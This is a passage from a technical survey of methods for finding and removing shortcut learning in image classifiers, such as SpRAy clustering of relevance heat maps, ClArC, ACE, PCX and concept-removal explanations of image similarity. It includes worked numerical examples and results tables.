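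$$L = D - W.$$

Its eigenvalues show how many groups the graph contains. To see why, take five images of horses. In three of them (h1, h2, h3) the heat falls on the animal, and in two (w1, w2) it falls on a watermark. Suppose the graph links the first three to each other and the last two to each other, with no link between the groups:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & -1 & 2 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

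If we give each image a number $v_i$, then

$$v^\top L v = \sum_{\text{linked pairs}} (v_i - v_j)^2.$$

An eigenvalue of zero requires this sum to be zero, so linked images must have the same number, but images in different groups can have different numbers. The lists (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) both meet this condition, and neither is a multiple of the other, so there are two zero eigenvalues. In a fully connected graph, every image would need the same number, so there would be only one zero eigenvalue.

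Groups in real data are rarely so separate. The table shows what happens when one stray link joins h3 to w1.

| Graph | Eigenvalues in ascending order |
|---|---|
| No link between the groups | 0, 0, 2, 3, 3 |
| One link between h3 and w1 | 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3, 4.17 |

The second eigenvalue is no longer zero but still small, and the largest jump comes after it. This jump is the eigengap, and the number of eigenvalues before it is the estimated number of groups. The estimate fails when groups overlap too much. Lapuschkin and colleagues demonstrated this with points from four overlapping distributions. They found a clear gap after the fourth eigenvalue when the overlap was moderate, but no clear gap when it was considerable. For photographs, they use a rescaled Laplacian to compare classes with different numbers of images.

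The eigenvectors also assign the images to groups. In the first graph, the two eigenvectors give h1, h2 and h3 the coordinates (1, 0) and the watermarked images the coordinates (0, 1). These coordinates are called the spectral embedding, and a clustering algorithm such as k-means can easily separate them. SpRAy can also draw the images on a plane with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. A person then looks at this picture, along with sample images and heat maps from each cluster, and decides what the images in each cluster have in common.

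### The photographer's tag

The watermark case comes from Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark that researchers had used for years, with 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, which describes small patches of an image, summarises the descriptions over the whole image and over seven parts of it, and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. Its average precision on horses was 80.45%, almost the same as the 81.60% of a neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had fine-tuned for the same categories.

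The Fisher vector model's heat maps had clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues, a sign of several separate clusters. For the neural network's heat maps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single cluster. The same was true of the photographs themselves, which the algorithm arranged by scene and colour. The tag covers only a few pixels, so it hardly affects the similarity of two photographs, but it dominates the heat map of a model that relies on it.

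Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies in the Fisher vector clusters. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings. The remaining two relied on a photographer's tag at the bottom of the picture, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

The researchers confirmed the finding by editing pictures. When they erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the model classified the picture as "horse". Erasing the tag left the neural network's score almost unchanged. Across the test images, the Fisher vector model also recognised horses in a considerably larger share of the horse images with a tag than of those without one, while the neural network did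 about equally well on both.

The hurdle cluster shows what heat maps add to such comparisons. Both models were better at recognising horses in pictures with hurdles, but the heat maps suggest that only the Fisher vector model relied on the hurdles themselves. In the neural network's maps, the relevance fell on the horse and the rider's knees. Photographs with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and that view may be easier for the network to recognise.

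### A shortcut in the neural network

The researchers already knew about the tag from looking at individual heat maps, so the horse images were a test of whether SpRAy could find a known pattern. The category "aeroplane" was a better test of whether it could find a new one. The neural network's heat maps for this category had unusually large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues, and in one small cluster the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the image. Earlier manual inspection had missed this pattern.

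The cause was a step in preparing the data. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this produces smooth bands of blue. To test whether the bands mattered, Lapuschkin and colleagues replaced them in several ways. Every replacement lowered the average "aeroplane" score. Random noise lowered it most, and plain sky blue lowered it less than cropping the picture to a square. On photographs of other things, adding a plain band of a suitable colour raised the "aeroplane" score. The experiment shows that the network used the padding, although the researchers note that the network did not rely mainly on it.

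SpRAy detects differences in the reasons for a label, so it can miss a shortcut that the model applies to nearly every image of a class. The Fisher vector model recognised boats mostly by the water below them, and the boats themselves counted as evidence against the label. This was true of almost all boat pictures, so most of them formed one main group, with only one or two weakly separated subgroups. For aeroplanes, the same model relied on empty background in the upper part of the picture. This strategy was visible in the t-SNE plot but much less so in the eigenvalues. Even when a class forms a single cluster, someone has to look at the heat maps to check whether the model is using a shortcut.

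### Scoring classes and removing a shortcut

Comparing eigenvalues by eye is practical for 20 categories but not for the thousand in ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore scored each class by how well its clusters separate. They applied Fisher discriminant analysis to the coordinates in the spectral embedding, which compares the scatter between clusters with the scatter within them. The scatter between clusters is the sum of squared distances from each cluster's mean to the overall mean. The scatter within clusters is the sum of squared distances from each image to its own cluster's mean.

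In one dimension the comparison is a simple ratio. If one cluster has images at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and the other at 0.9 and 1.0, the scatter between clusters is 0.376 and the scatter within them is 0.025, a ratio of about 15. If the images are at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 in one cluster and at 0.5 and 0.9 in the other, the ratio is about 0.12. With many dimensions, the analysis looks for the directions that separate the clusters best. Nobody knows the right number of clusters beforehand, so Anders and colleagues compute the separability $R$ for a set $\mathbb{K}$ of different clusterings and take the average:

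$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{\mathbf{C}\in\mathbb{K}} R(\mathbf{C}).$$

A class with a high $\tau$ is worth inspecting, but the score alone cannot identify a shortcut. The horse class, for example, would also score highly if the network recognised some horses by the head and others by the legs, which are both legitimate features. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a feature is a shortcut often depends on expert knowledge and on what people expect of the model.

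Once a person has identified a shortcut, the clusters provide examples of images with and without it. Anders and colleagues use these examples in two methods for removing the shortcut from the network, together called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). Both can start by training a linear classifier to separate the two sets of images by their activations at a chosen layer. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, form a vector $v$ that points in the direction of the shortcut.

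The augmentative version (A-ClArC) adds the shortcut to images from other classes and continues training. If watermarks appear equally often on horses and cars, they no longer predict the label, and the network has to use something else. The projective version (P-ClArC) leaves the trained weights unchanged and inserts a new step into the network, which replaces the activations $x$ of every image with

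$$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)x + vv^\top z,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is the average activation of images without the shortcut. The formula removes whatever $x$ has along $v$ and puts the average value in its place. Suppose an image has the activations (5, 2), the direction of the shortcut is (1, 0), and the average image without it has the activations (1, 3). The result is (1, 2), so the first number takes the average value and the second stays as it was.

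This works only if the network encodes everything else at right angles to $v$. If part of what distinguishes a horse's legs also lies along $v$, the projection erases that too. Anders and colleagues call the right-angle condition a strong assumption, but they report that their methods significantly reduced reliance on shortcuts in networks trained on datasets including ImageNet.

### How well the clusters recover known groups

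In the watermark case, nobody had labels to check every cluster against. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on images with a known shortcut. They used five datasets, each with two classes and one feature correlated with the class.

- Squares: artificial images of a small square, to be classified by its brightness. The shortcut is the brightness of the background.
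- CelebA Smiling: faces with or without a smile. The shortcut is the opacity of a watermark that the researchers added to every picture.
- CelebA Blond: faces with or without blond hair. The shortcut is gender.
- Camelyon17: microscope images of healthy or cancerous tissue. The shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- Follicles: microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The shortcut is the size of the follicle.

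Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of class and shortcut. Delzer and Bender made two versions of the first four datasets, with 1,000 images each for training and validation. In the symmetric version, each class contains a rare group of ten images in which the shortcut points to the wrong class. In the asymmetric version, only one class has such a group. They kept Follicles in its original form, with 1,507 images and a weaker correlation between class and shortcut.

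The networks they trained on these images relied heavily on the shortcuts. On symmetric Squares, the network classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly, which contained the same correlation, but only 51.1% of test images with equal numbers from each group. To find the groups, the researchers ran SpRAy on maps from a variant of LRP that can restrict the backward pass to chosen channels. The table shows the results for the rarer groups.

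| Dataset | True size of each rarer group | Images SpRAy placed there | Share of those placed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 100 and 82 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 100 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 20 and 58 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 10 | no usable groups | – |
| Blond, both versions | 10 per rare group | no usable groups | – |
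| Camelyon17, symmetric | 10 and 10 | usable in one class only: 11 | 73 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 82 |
| Follicles | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 76 and 63 |

SpRAy was reliable only on Squares, where the shortcut is simple and easy to see. Its unreliability on the watermark in CelebA Smiling surprised Delzer and Bender, because SpRAy had previously found a photographer's tag in horse pictures. But the tag was either present or absent and appeared in a fifth of the horse pictures, whereas the watermark was in every face picture at varying strength, and the rare group made up one fiftieth of its class.

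SpRAy computes its clusters without human labels, but even the successful results needed a good deal of human work. Automatic clustering of the spectral embedding almost never gave usable groups, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size. The researchers instead plotted the embedding with t-SNE and a similar technique, UMAP, under many settings, and outlined the clusters by hand in a program called ViRelAy. They also had to try different layers and numbers of eigenvectors. They already knew what the shortcut was, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have got the same results.

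Some of the failures may have revealed other features that the network used. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of some pictures and happened to appear in only one class. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted these as failures because they were looking for groupings by hospital and by gender. They suggest that the background was also correlated with hair colour in their sample, in which case the network may have used it, but they had no labels to check this.

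The appearance of individual heat maps was a poor guide to how well they clustered. On the CelebA images, maps that made sense to a person did not always produce good clusters, while on Squares some poor-looking maps produced good ones. The researchers conclude that good clustering depends on maps being consistent within a group and distinct between groups.

Delzer and Bender then used the groups to correct the networks, comparing five methods. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) gives more weight in training to the groups on which the network does worst. P-ClArC is the projection described above. RR-ClArC, a later, related method, penalises the network during training for sensitivity to the direction of the shortcut. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) needs no group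 labels. It alters images until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the class has changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

The table gives the accuracy on test images, averaged over the four groups, for two of the datasets.

| Method | Smiling, symmetric: true labels | Smiling, symmetric: SpRAy labels | Follicles: true labels | Follicles: SpRAy labels |
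|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.3 | 51.3 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| DFR | 57.5 | 54.0 | 82.7 | 76.1 |
| Group DRO | 56.3 | 59.6 | 79.2 | 73.5 |
| P-ClArC | 65.9 | 64.6 | 76.6 | 78.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 68.7 | 57.0 | 79.8 | 68.8 |
| CFKD (no group labels) | 79.6 | 79.6 | 83.9 | 83.9 |

Labels from SpRAy usually gave smaller improvements than true labels, and on Follicles they left RR-ClArC worse than no correction. In a few cases SpRAy's labels gave better results than true labels. Delzer and Bender attribute these cases to chance in choosing the final model, because for most datasets the validation images included only two from each rare group. CFKD had the best average in six of the nine dataset versions, but it had a different kind of help from a teacher, a second network trained on balanced data as a stand-in for a human expert.

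### When the same reason appears in different places

The main weakness of comparing heat maps cell by cell is that it can separate images the model classified for the same reason. Among the horse images, SpRAy split those classified by the tag into two clusters according to the format of the photograph, presumably because resizing to a square grid gives the tag a different position and shape in each format. A person can easily merge two such clusters, but if the tag could appear anywhere in the picture, it might not form a cluster at all.

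The opposite error is to group images because their heat falls in the same place, even though they were classified for different reasons. In the simplified example below, each map has four cells and a total relevance of 6. The last two columns split that total between two channels of an inner layer, one that responds to lettering and one that responds to legs.

| Image | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Lettering channel | Leg channel |
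|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark on the left | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Watermark on the right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Hoof on the left | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Over the four cells, the two watermark maps are about 8.5 apart, while the left watermark and hoof maps are only 1.4 apart. SpRAy would therefore link the left watermark to the hoof. Shrinking the maps to a coarser grid makes small shifts matter less, but each cell then covers more of the picture, so different reasons are more likely to fall in the same cell.

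One remedy is to align the images before computing the maps. This suits brain scans, because software can warp each scan to a common template so that a given cell covers roughly the same anatomy in every patient. Photographs of horses have no such template, because the horse can stand anywhere and face any direction. Alignment also doesn't separate two reasons based on the same part of an image, such as a patch's texture and its colour.

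Another remedy is to cluster the relevance at an inner layer, as Delzer and Bender did. Different channels in that layer tend to respond to different properties, so they can separate two reasons that overlap in the picture. In the example, the distance by channel is 0 between the two watermarks and about 8.5 between a watermark and the hoof, so the two watermarks are grouped apart from the hoof, as we want. Clustering by the relevance of individual concepts extends this idea.

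The right layer depends on the shortcut. For the background brightness in Squares, Delzer and Bender got clearer groups from layer 6 than from layer 12, the second-to-last. For the other datasets with usable groups, the last layers before the output usually worked best. They found no way to choose a layer except by trying several and looking at each result, which is difficult when the shortcut is unknown. People also can't read relevance at a deep layer as a picture, so they have to work out a cluster's common reason from its images.

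Each channel of an inner layer is still a grid, so it keeps information about position. The example removes this information by summing the relevance over all the cells of a channel. That would be a mistake where position is part of the reason. The padding in the aeroplane pictures stood out because its relevance lay along the edges. If the relevance were summed over each channel, a smooth blue band at the edge could look the same as clear sky around the aeroplane, and the cluster that exposed the shortcut might disappear.

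## Grouping images by the concepts the network uses

Grouping images by concepts, such as stripes or lettering, can keep together images that clustering by heat map would separate because the concept appears in different positions. The methods differ in how they find concepts in a network's activations and in whether they measure a concept's presence or the network's use of it. A concept can be present but unused, as when a watermark changes the activations for a photograph without affecting the label the network assigns.

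### Clustering the activations of several layers

The simplest approach is to cluster the activations themselves. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, Liu and Arık (2020) train a separate autoencoder for each of several layers, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the input from them. At each layer, they then group the compressed activations around cluster centres, or centroids. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they use four layers of a residual network, compressing the activations at each layer to 20 numbers and grouping them into 15 clusters.

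The clusters also form a simpler model that imitates the network, called a surrogate. If $p(z_k \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ belongs to cluster $z_k$, and $p(y \mid z_k)$ is the share of training images in that cluster with label $y$, the surrogate predicts

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(y \mid z_k)\,p(z_k \mid x).$$

Suppose an image belongs to one cluster with probability 0.8 and to another with probability 0.2, and horses make up 90% of the first cluster and 50% of the second. The probability of "horse" is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. The full surrogate averages the predictions from all the chosen layers.

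On CIFAR-10, the surrogate gave the same label as the network for 92.3% of the test images. On CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 broad categories, agreement fell to 61%. Therefore, the clusters lost much of the information that determined the network's labels on the harder task.

Clusters from the first layer mostly shared colours and simple shapes, and one of them contained both a cat and a frog. Clusters from the last layer were finer than the class labels; one contained only horses' bodies facing the same way. Users can give some layers more weight than others when searching for similar images. With equal weights, the search found images that matched in both appearance and content. In a study with 18 people and 316 trials, participants picked the training image most like a test image. They chose one found by this method 130 times, and one of the nearest neighbours in the network's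 final features 56 times. The study measured how plausible the matches seemed to people, and Liu and Arık note that people need not agree with the model about which images are similar.

### What a centroid leaves out

*Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) replaces the network's classifier with centroids. Its method, KMEx, keeps the part of the network that computes an image's embedding, the list of numbers the classifier receives. It runs k-means on the embeddings of each class's training images and gives a new image the class of the nearest centroid. To show what a centroid stands for, KMEx displays the training images closest to that centroid.

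The classifier's own weights for a class are less typical of its images than a centroid is. In a network that averages each channel and then applies one linear layer, the score for a class is the dot product of the image's embedding and that class's weights, plus a constant, so the network in effect compares every image with the weights. *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) measured how closely the weights match the embeddings for handwritten digits, everyday objects and 200 species of bird. The cosine similarity between a class's weights and the embeddings of its images averaged only about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction, compared with between 0.79 and 0.93 for a single centroid per class. Training pushes the weights towards whatever separates a class from the others, which can be far from where the images of the class lie.

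Replacing the weights with centroids hardly affected accuracy, which fell from 79.1% to 78.6% on the birds. Boubekki and Clemmensen also clustered the activations at each position in the image, which gives a map of the concepts in each region. When they used only the last block of layers, accuracy on the birds was 75.2%. Adding two earlier blocks made the maps more detailed but lowered accuracy to 52.8%.

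Centroids can divide a class even in networks with a single linear output layer, where the method of Lam and colleagues would put the whole class in one group. But a centroid describes only where a group of images lies in the embedding, and the classifier may not use the property that sets the group apart. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for legs and one for grass, and the "horse" score is twice the first number. Four horses have the embeddings (3, 0), (4, 0), (3, 9) and (4, 9). With two clusters, k-means separates the horses on grass from the others, because the second number varies more. The first and third horses end up in different clusters, even though they get the same score for the same reason.

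Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that KMEx produces a new model that computes predictions differently from the original. The new model gives each image the label of its nearest centroid, so that centroid fully explains the decision. For the original network, the centroid explains how the earlier layers arrange the images but not how the classifier uses that arrangement.

### Finding concepts in pieces of images

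Clustering whole images also cannot separate a horse from the meadow behind it if the two usually appear together. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues therefore cluster pieces of images in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). Their method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), works on one class at a time. They applied it to 100 ImageNet classes, using 50 training images of each. ACE has three steps.

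1. Segment: an algorithm called SLIC divides each image into patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It does this three times, producing 15, 50 and 80 patches, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
2. Cluster: ACE enlarges each patch to the size of a normal input, fills the remaining area with grey and passes it through the network. It then runs k-means with 25 clusters on the activations at a late layer.
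3. Discard outliers: ACE keeps the 40 patches closest to each cluster's centre. It also removes clusters that are very small or come from only a few images, such as patches of grass from one photograph of a police van.

ACE treats each remaining cluster as a concept and scores its importance with an existing measure, TCAV. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly in the concept's direction. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training images of basketball and found jerseys in 48.

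When the researchers removed the five most important concepts from images that the network had classified correctly, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images. They also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network recognised more than 80% of these collages. People found the concepts coherent too. Given six patches, participants picked out the one that did not belong 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts.

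ACE explains a class as a whole and does not divide its images into groups. A high TCAV score for jerseys means that making the activations more jersey-like would raise the basketball score for most images, but it does not show which images' labels depended on a jersey.

ACE can also give quite different explanations for similar images. Lam and colleagues extended it to new images by dividing them into patches and assigning each patch to the nearest concept. For several photographs that a network had labelled "female", the parts ACE highlighted were less consistent than those from any other method they compared (it also did poorly as a baseline in their masking tests). They attribute this to the sensitivity and randomness of the segmentation and clustering. SLIC uses only colour and position, so a small change in lighting or pose can move the border of a patch. An eye may then share a patch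 with an eyebrow in one photograph and with a cheek in the next, and the two patches may fall into different clusters. K-means usually starts from random centres, so another run can group the same patches into different concepts.

Boubekki and Clemmensen raise a more basic objection. ACE segments images without using the network, so it explains regions that SLIC selected and may miss the concepts inside the network. Enlarged patches are also probably unlike the images the network was trained on, so its activations for a patch may poorly reflect how it processes the same area in a full photograph.

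The similarity measure is another weak point. ACE uses the network's activations to judge which patches are alike, and Ghorbani and colleagues used a network trained on the large ImageNet dataset. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) reports that with networks trained on smaller datasets, ACE often clustered unrelated patches and its concepts had little or no consistency. Even on ImageNet, Ghorbani and colleagues found some incoherent concepts, though never among a class's five most important. They also found apparent duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny water. They leave open whether the network represents these surfaces differently.

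### Typical ways of reaching a class

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat et al., 2023) introduces Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), a method that measures how much the network used each concept. PCX treats each channel of a chosen layer as a concept. It uses LRP to compute each channel's relevance to the class score and sums this over all positions. This gives each image a vector $\nu$ with one entry per concept. A concept that is present but has no effect on the score gets a relevance near zero.

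PCX next looks for groups among the vectors of each class. Suppose the vectors contain only the relevance of legs and of lettering. Horses that the network recognises by their legs lie around (6, 0), and those it recognises by a watermark lie around (1, 5). If the two groups are equally large, the average of the whole class is (3.5, 2.5), which is typical of no image. PCX therefore fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the class as several overlapping clouds of points:

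$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\,\mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k).$$

For class $k$, each component $i$ has a share $\lambda_i^k$ of the images, a mean $\mu_i^k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i^k$, which describes how much each relevance varies and how the relevances vary together. Dreyer and colleagues call each component a prototype, a typical way the network predicts the class, and illustrate it with the training image closest to its mean.

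To explain a new prediction, PCX finds the most likely component and subtracts its mean from $\nu$. An image with the vector (5, 1) belongs with the horses recognised by their legs, and the difference is (−1, 1), so the network used the legs less than usual and the lettering more. If the standard deviations in this group are 2 for legs and 0.5 for lettering, the legs are half a standard deviation from the mean and the lettering is two, which makes the lettering the unusual part of the prediction. When $\log p^k(\nu)$ is very low for the whole vector, PCX treats the prediction as an outlier.

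Dreyer and colleagues compared relevances with plain activations in five tests on ImageNet. Each table cell gives the scores for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, averaged over layers. Higher scores are better. A channel's activation is its highest value at any position.

| Test | What it measures | Relevances | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Fall in the class score as the nearest prototype's main concepts are set to zero | 12.2, 14.2, 7.4 | 11.9, 12.5, 6.3 |
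| Stability | Similarity of prototypes fitted to different subsets of the data | 91.7, 90.6, 96.1 | 99.3, 99.2, 99.1 |
| Sparseness | Concentration of a prototype on few concepts | 37.1, 36.6, 37.0 | 7.1, 4.9, 9.8 |
| Coverage | Share of new images assigned to the right one of eight related species (%) | 56.4, 66.5, 71.3 | 27.5, 39.5, 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | Separation of those eight species from five others, where 50 is chance | 70.9, 78.8, 82.8 | 54.3, 57.7, 57.3 |

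Relevances gave much sparser prototypes than activations and separated the species far better, but they were only slightly more faithful and their prototypes were less stable. The coverage test also has limited bearing on group explanations because it uses species as known groups, whereas PCX is meant to find unknown groups within a single class. Relevances may have an advantage in this test because, unlike activations, they already depend on a class score.

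Gaussian mixtures did somewhat better than k-means, which ignores covariance. With relevances, k-means reached a coverage of 55.7%, 62.8% and 66.9%. More prototypes per class improved coverage, sparseness and outlier detection, but made the prototypes less stable. Overall faithfulness did not rise significantly, but it rose when the researchers removed only the top 10% of concepts. This suggests that finer groups better describe the main reasons for an image's classification, but not the minor ones.

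The ImageNet class "carton" shows how a typical prediction can rely on a shortcut. The most characteristic concept of its prototype was a grey watermark of Chinese characters across the whole image. Checking only for outliers would have missed this, because using the watermark was normal for the class. Among the outliers, Dreyer and colleagues found a cluster of cartons with cats inside, for which the network used features of cats as evidence for "carton". When they increased the number of prototypes, this cluster got its own. The number of groups a class appears to have therefore depends partly on how many prototypes the user chooses.

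PCX can also flag images unlike anything in the training data. For networks trained on birds, it distinguished such images with an average score of 98.0, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best of three methods designed for this task averaged 92.0. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, one of those methods did slightly better than PCX on average. In one failure, PCX treated a blurry photograph of something else as a typical "Windsor tie" because the network had learned to associate blur with that class from many low-resolution training images.

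Dreyer and colleagues warn that the covariance estimates become unstable with few images. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so each component's full covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. Treating each channel as one concept is also a simplification, because a channel can respond to several unrelated properties.

### Removing concepts from a pair of images

Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, explain why a network places two images close together in its embedding. They find concepts with a sparse autoencoder. Like the autoencoder of Liu and Arık, it encodes its input and then reconstructs it. But its code can be much longer than the embedding, and most of the numbers in it are zero for any one image. Each number is the strength of one concept, and each concept has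 a fixed direction in the embedding. The embedding $\mathbf{a}$ of an image is then approximately

$$\mathbf{a} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{c} u_k \mathbf{v}_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the strength of concept $k$ in the image, $\mathbf{v}_k$ is its direction, and $c$ is the number of concepts. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training needs no labels, and a concept can combine many channels.

To find out how much a concept contributes to the similarity $f(\mathbf{a}_1, \mathbf{a}_2)$ of two images, the method removes the concept from one image at a time. Removing concept $k$ from image 1 means subtracting $u_{1,k}\mathbf{v}_k$ from its embedding. The importance of the concept is the sum of the two falls in similarity:

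$$\Delta_k = \big[f(\mathbf{a}_1,\mathbf{a}_2) - f(\mathbf{a}_1 - u_{1,k}\mathbf{v}_k,\,\mathbf{a}_2)\big] + \big[f(\mathbf{a}_1,\mathbf{a}_2) - f(\mathbf{a}_1,\,\mathbf{a}_2 - u_{2,k}\mathbf{v}_k)\big].$$

The group explanation is the mean of these importances over all pairs of images in the group. Users must supply the group, for example from labels, a search result or a cluster in the embedding.

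In a small example, the concepts legs and lettering have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Images A, B and C have embeddings (3, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 4), and similarity is the dot product. The similarity of A and C is 3 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 7. Removing lettering only from A changes its embedding to (3, 0) and lowers the similarity to 3, a fall of 4. Removing it only from C also lowers the similarity to 3, so the importance of lettering for this pair is 4 + 4 = 8.

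| Pair | Dot product | Importance of legs | Importance of lettering | Sum of importances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| A and C | 7 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| B and C | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean | 5 | 7.33 | 2.67 | 10 |

The group's explanation is 7.33 for legs and 2.67 for lettering. The lettering value comes entirely from the pair A and C, since B has no lettering. A mean can give weight to a concept that some images in the group lack, so only the individual pairs show how widely a reason applies.

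In every row, the importances add up to twice the dot product. Roberts and colleagues prove that this always holds if similarity is the dot product and the concepts reconstruct both embeddings exactly. Removing concept $k$ from image 1 lowers the dot product by $u_{1,k}\mathbf{v}_k^\top\mathbf{a}_2$. Summing these falls over all concepts gives

$$\Big(\sum_k u_{1,k}\mathbf{v}_k\Big)^{\!\top}\mathbf{a}_2 = \mathbf{a}_1^\top\mathbf{a}_2,$$

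and removing the concepts from image 2 gives the same amount again. If the reconstruction misses a part $\mathbf{r}_1$ of the first embedding and $\mathbf{r}_2$ of the second, the sum is instead $2\,\mathbf{a}_1^\top\mathbf{a}_2 - \mathbf{r}_1^\top\mathbf{a}_2 - \mathbf{r}_2^\top\mathbf{a}_1$.

The theorem guarantees that the importances account for the whole similarity, but not that the concepts mean anything. The coordinates of the embedding reconstruct it exactly, so treating each coordinate as a concept would also satisfy the theorem.

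It also does not extend to cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two embeddings, because removing a concept changes one of those lengths. For A and C, the cosine similarity is 0.54, but the importances are −0.21 for legs and −0.12 for lettering, which add up to −0.33 instead of 1.07. The effect is extreme here because there are only two concepts. With hundreds, removing one usually changes the length much less.

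A concept can contribute to the similarity between two images even if only one of them contains it, because concept directions can overlap. Suppose one image contains only a truck, with the direction (1, 0), and another contains only a car, with the direction (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, and removing the truck from the first image reduces it to zero. When Roberts and colleagues masked a truck in a picture, its similarity to a picture with a car and no truck fell, presumably because both vehicles have wheels and windows.

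### Tests on collages and clothing

Roberts and colleagues tested the method on embeddings from six pretrained networks: DINOv2, DINOv3, ResNet50, ConvNeXt, ViT and SigLIP. Because ordinary photographs rarely come with a complete list of their contents, they made collages of four CIFAR-10 pictures, each from a different class, using one fixed picture per class. They trained sparse autoencoders with ten concepts on 2,000 collages and matched each class to the concept that best indicated its presence. Averaged over the classes, these concepts identified a class with 90% to 99.8% accuracy, depending on the network and the type of autoencoder.

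One test swapped the concepts that distinguish two collages, such as a truck in one and a ship in the other, between their embeddings. This should leave the pair's similarity unchanged. The median difference was within 10% of the original score for cosine similarity, and in nearly all cases for Euclidean distance. This alone is weak evidence, because a swap that did nothing would also leave the similarity unchanged. A second test ruled out that possibility by removing a concept that two collages shared, which lowered their cosine similarity in 91% to 95% of pairs and their similarity by Euclidean distance in 86% to 95%.

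The researchers also compared removing a concept from the embedding with masking it in the picture. A masked picture may be so unlike a real photograph that the network's response to it reveals little about how it responds to real ones. They measured this problem in two ways. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the whole set of changed embeddings has moved from the originals, and the outlier score measures how far individual changed embeddings lie from their nearest original neighbours. The table compares concept removal with the best result from six kinds of masking, including black, grey, blur and random noise, and lower values are better.

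| Network | Wasserstein distance: concept removal | Wasserstein distance: best masking | Outlier score: concept removal | Outlier score: best masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| DINOv2 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.06 |
| DINOv3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| ResNet50 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| SigLIP | 0.14 | 0.18 | 1.08 | 1.39 |
| ViT | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 1.22 |

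Concept removal stayed closer to the original embeddings than masking did for every network, although the Wasserstein distances for DINOv3 are equal after rounding. This may be partly because concept removal is a smaller change. The masks covered a quarter of the collage and made the picture in it unrecognisable. A small change can stay close to the data without removing the concept completely.

On VITON-HD, a set of photographs of people wearing tops, the masks covered only the 10% of pixels that activated a concept most. Concept removal then did better only with dictionaries of at least about 200 concepts. Smaller dictionaries have broader concepts, so removing one changes more of the embedding.

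Finally, Roberts and colleagues tested how well the explanation predicts the similarity. They computed the importances of 1,500 concepts for 3,000 random pairs of images, fitted a linear regression to 80% of the pairs and used it to predict the similarity of the rest. They report $R^2$, the share of the variation in similarity that the regression predicts, averaged over the six networks.

| Explanation | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
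|---|---|---|
| Concept removal | 0.94 | 0.87 |
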